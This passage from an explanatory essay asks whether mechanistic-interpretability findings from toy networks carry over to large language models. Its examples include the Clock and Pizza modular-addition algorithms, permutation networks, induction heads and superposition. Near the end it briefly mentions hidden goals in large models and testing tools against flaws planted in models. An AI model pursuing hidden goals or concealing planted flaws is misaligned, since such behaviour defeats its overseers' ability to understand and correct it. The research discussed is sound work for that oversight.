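sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

score for c = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
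            = cos(w(a+b−c))
```

On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 3 hours to 10 o'clock, the network would start with angles of 90 and 300 degrees. The first two lines give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The score is 1 for one o'clock and 0.87 for twelve and two o'clock.

With 113 hours, any single frequency would give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost tied with the right one. The network solves this by using five frequencies at once. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2, because the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

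Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Deleting any one of them made the network perform much worse, but deleting everything else from the logits reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The results were broadly the same when the researchers changed the starting weights, the number of layers or the number of hours on the clock.

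Nanda and colleagues also used their account to explain grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the network had begun to build the circular method after about 1,400 passes, long before its test accuracy improved. Test accuracy jumped when the network discarded the answers it had memorised. Barez and colleagues say that grokking is where researchers have most completely demonstrated such measures of hidden progress. They add that researchers usually work out the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, so they have to understand the final mechanism before they can track its growth. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their measures work only for this task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

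### A second way to do the same sums

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change in a network's design leads it to learn a different algorithm. Zhong and Liu's team call the algorithm that Nanda's team found the Clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do using attention. When they trained a network with its attention fixed in advance, it learned the other algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

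A Pizza network also arranges the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to one o'clock, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line closest to the midpoint. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre, even when their sums differ.

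The two algorithms give different scores:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The extra factor is 0.97 for neighbours such as 12 and 1, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, which are almost opposite. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its inputs are far apart. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they restricted it to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Someone who had not considered the Pizza formula might have accepted 75 per cent as decent support for the Clock.

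The network makes up for the Pizza's weakness by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. It got 33 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers trained many networks, varying attention from fixed to normal. The learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the Pizza algorithm in networks trained on modular addition.

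Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clear circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Their cutoff for a circle was strict, and they had weakened the attention in many of the networks, so circles may be more common in standard designs. But even on this one simple task, knowing how one network worked was a poor guide to how the others did.

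Whether the finding generalises also depends on how abstractly researchers describe it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. A more abstract description can cover more networks, but it is less useful for predicting what any one of them will do. For example, "the network puts numbers on circles" is true of both Clock and Pizza networks, but a reader couldn't predict from it that a Pizza network struggles with opposite numbers.

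### Three accounts of one tiny network

Researchers correctly explained one network trained on modular addition, then found that others worked differently. In another toy task, combining two permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects), they had trouble agreeing about the same kind of network. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which reuses this task, trains on 40 per cent of the pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs contain no new permutations, so a network can do well on them only by learning how permutations combine.

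In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks with a single hidden layer. Mathematicians can represent each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up the matrices for two input permutations, multiply them, and choose the permutation whose matrix matches the product.

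In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. Instead, most neurons took only a few values, each shared by a block of permutations called a coset. A block might contain all the permutations that put object 1 in place 5. A typical neuron added a number for the first input to a number for the second, and the two cancelled exactly when the combined permutation belonged to a particular block. Checking all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the permutation.

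Stander and colleagues tested their explanation on 128 networks. If it is right, the two inputs play different roles, so swapping their embeddings should hurt accuracy. Swapping them cut accuracy from 99.99 per cent to 1 per cent. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value function. If a neuron checks whether two numbers cancel, this change should help, because the neuron can then respond to a mismatch in either direction. The loss fell, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict.

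Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were incomplete. The earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. In the new account, the network learns a set of vectors that the permutations shuffle among themselves. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so this set takes 25 neurons. This explains why networks in the first study learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

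The team also used a stricter test than the earlier ones, turning each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but a program based on a correct explanation can prove that most answers are right with less computation. The program based on the coset explanation gave a minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for all 100 networks. The one based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of these departed from their explanation in specific ways.

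Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset study's causal tests on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the account. A guarantee of 0 per cent is also weak evidence against it, as they accept, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a proof and may do it badly.

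These studies count against Casper's view that toy tasks are easy because people can guess the mechanism. Experts proposed two reasonable mechanisms for a very small network, and both left out much of how it works. But the studies also give the defenders little support. The researchers could explain only about half of the networks, even with every possible input and a large body of mathematics about the task, and nobody has those advantages with a language model. The defenders can fairly say that the explanations improved and that the new test showed where they failed, but that test relies on symmetries that ordinary language doesn't have.

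### The indirect object circuit on changed sentences

A finding can fail in another network, as modular addition shows, or on new inputs to the same network. The three-step rule of Wang and colleagues failed on Casper's sentence about roller skates, but GPT-2 small completed the sentence correctly. Either the model used other components for that sentence, or the circuit could do more than the rule implied.

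Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) with sentences that repeat both names, so discarding the repeated name no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small reused all of the circuit's components on these sentences and added only some input connections. The circuit could still choose the right name, and the researchers found a separate explanation for this.

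So the list of components carried over to new sentences better than the description of what they do. This helps in choosing where in the model to intervene, but it helps less in predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar sentence, which requires the right description. The result also covers only variations on one type of sentence in one small model.

### Induction heads in larger models

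Induction heads are the strongest case of a mechanism that researchers found in a toy model and then found again in large ones. They continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada" again. The model can predict "Quill" in two steps:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next, so the token "Quill" now carries a record that "Ada" came before it.
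2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that carries this record. It finds "Quill" and raises its logit.

Induction heads need at least two layers, and researchers first worked out the mechanism in two-layer transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then made a much bigger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

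The researchers rated the strength of their evidence separately for each type of model. In small attention-only models, they ablated the induction heads and saw the effect, and they called this evidence strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, they rated the evidence as medium but still causal. For large models, they rated it as medium and only correlational, because they had seen induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improved but had not ablated them.

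In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ablations to compare two kinds of attention heads in 12 language models: induction heads and function vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". The models, especially the larger ones, relied mainly on function vector heads to learn from a few examples. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed during training.

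The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because learning a task from a few examples is different from predicting later tokens better. Large models do have induction heads, as the toy models suggested, but the heads are mostly not what lets large models learn from examples. The 2022 evidence for their importance was weakest in models of that size.

Trott tested how consistently the simpler half of the mechanism appears. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine training runs of each. These heads appeared in every run after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and attended to the previous token more strongly. The layer where they formed was much less predictable. In the smallest model, it was the third layer in some runs and the fourth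 in others.

The growth of these heads over training correlated at 0.99 between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than the shared timing, because any two curves that start low and rise once will be strongly correlated. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and says further work is needed to establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

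*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed complete circuits for several tasks, including the indirect object task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The components for a task appeared after a similar amount of training at each size. Heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took over, but the algorithm stayed the same. The same algorithm could also appear in models of different sizes.

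This is the best evidence that circuit findings can hold across changes in scale. However, the study covered a single family of models with similar designs and the same training data, and it used tasks simple enough for the small models to do. DeepSeek's R1 has about 240 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

### The toy model of superposition

A toy model can also show that something is possible, and so suggest what to look for in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, is the most influential example. The researchers trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover it:

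```
h        = W x
recovery = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

In a simplified version, the network has to store two features in one number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could store the first feature exactly and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. It then recovers either one perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both occur they cancel and the network recovers neither. Both occur with probability p², and the squared error is then 2, so the expected squared error is 2p².

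| How often each feature occurs | Error if one feature has the space to itself | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| half the time | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| one time in ten | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Sharing is better whenever each feature occurs less than a third of the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in their trained networks, which kept only the most important features when features were common. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, often in regular arrangements such as triangles and pentagons.

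If language models store rare features the way the toy model does, researchers should be able to recover them by searching for a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this, and a year after the toy model paper, Bricken and colleagues reported using them to find readable features in a one-layer language model. Researchers later used SAEs to find readable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a toy model led to a tool that works, at least partly, on a commercial model.

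But the prediction could have succeeded for other reasons. Elhage and colleagues built rare, independent features into their data, so the experiment shows how a network handles such features but not whether language consists of them. Half of the error that SAEs leave isn't the kind that missing features would produce, and Cammarata now disputes that superposition explains the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. The toy model justified looking for overlapping features in large models, but researchers had to study the large models to learn how much the overlap explains.

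### Choosing tasks because they are easy to study

Defenders hope that mechanisms recur widely enough for researchers to learn about large models by studying small ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, say that the universality hypothesis, if true, may allow this. But even universal mechanisms would help only if researchers had studied a fair selection of them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers often choose models and tasks because they are easy to interpret.

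Suppose a model has 100 behaviours, ten of which have compact mechanisms. If researchers study those ten and explain nine, their 90 per cent success rate could mislead people, because their method might explain only 9 per cent of the model's behaviours.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of task matters this much. Stander and colleagues think toy projects have succeeded largely because a distinct circuit emerged that matched the true structure of the task. Aghzal and colleagues say most of the successful explanations of language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, where a few components and positions in the text account for the behaviour. A typical pair of prompts is "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet is". The researcher knows in advance that "keys" matters and can change it without changing much else.

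Their web agent had none of these advantages, and circuit methods explained little of its behaviour. A probe still predicted its errors fairly well, so some methods can work on a task that is too messy for circuit analysis.

Starting with easy cases is sensible in a young field, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat success on them as evidence about other cases.

### When a small model can stand in for a large one

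Generalising from small models to large ones is safest when there is a reason to expect the mechanism to recur. Trott suggests looking for functions closely tied to the tokens a model processes and to its training objective. Any model that predicts text benefits from knowing the previous token, so it makes sense that previous-token heads appear in every size he tested. But nothing about modular addition favours the Clock algorithm over the Pizza algorithm, so researchers had no good reason to expect models with different architectures to use the same one.

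Researchers also need several training runs. If a mechanism appears in all nine runs of a model, it could still be absent from up to 28 per cent of runs in general, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Most developers release only one run of each model. The released models also reflect commercial and research interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions that researchers can use now.

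To get the strongest evidence, researchers would study a mechanism in the smaller models of a family, then write down predictions about a larger one before examining it. They would predict whether the mechanism exists there and how much ablating it would harm the model. They would also ablate the most plausible rival mechanism. If researchers had done this for induction heads, they would have been right to predict that the heads exist in large models but wrong to predict that large models depend on them to learn from a few examples, and they would have discovered the error three years earlier.

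Methods may carry over to new models even when findings don't. If automated tools could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers would have less need to generalise from earlier models. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. They would also have to show that the tools work on large models, for example by using them to find flaws that other people had planted in them.

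Researchers can't use small models to study behaviour that those models don't have. Lieberum and colleagues had to use the full-sized Chinchilla to study how a model answers multiple-choice questions, because smaller models lacked the skill. Long-term planning and hidden goals may also be absent from small models, in which case researchers will have to study the models that have them.
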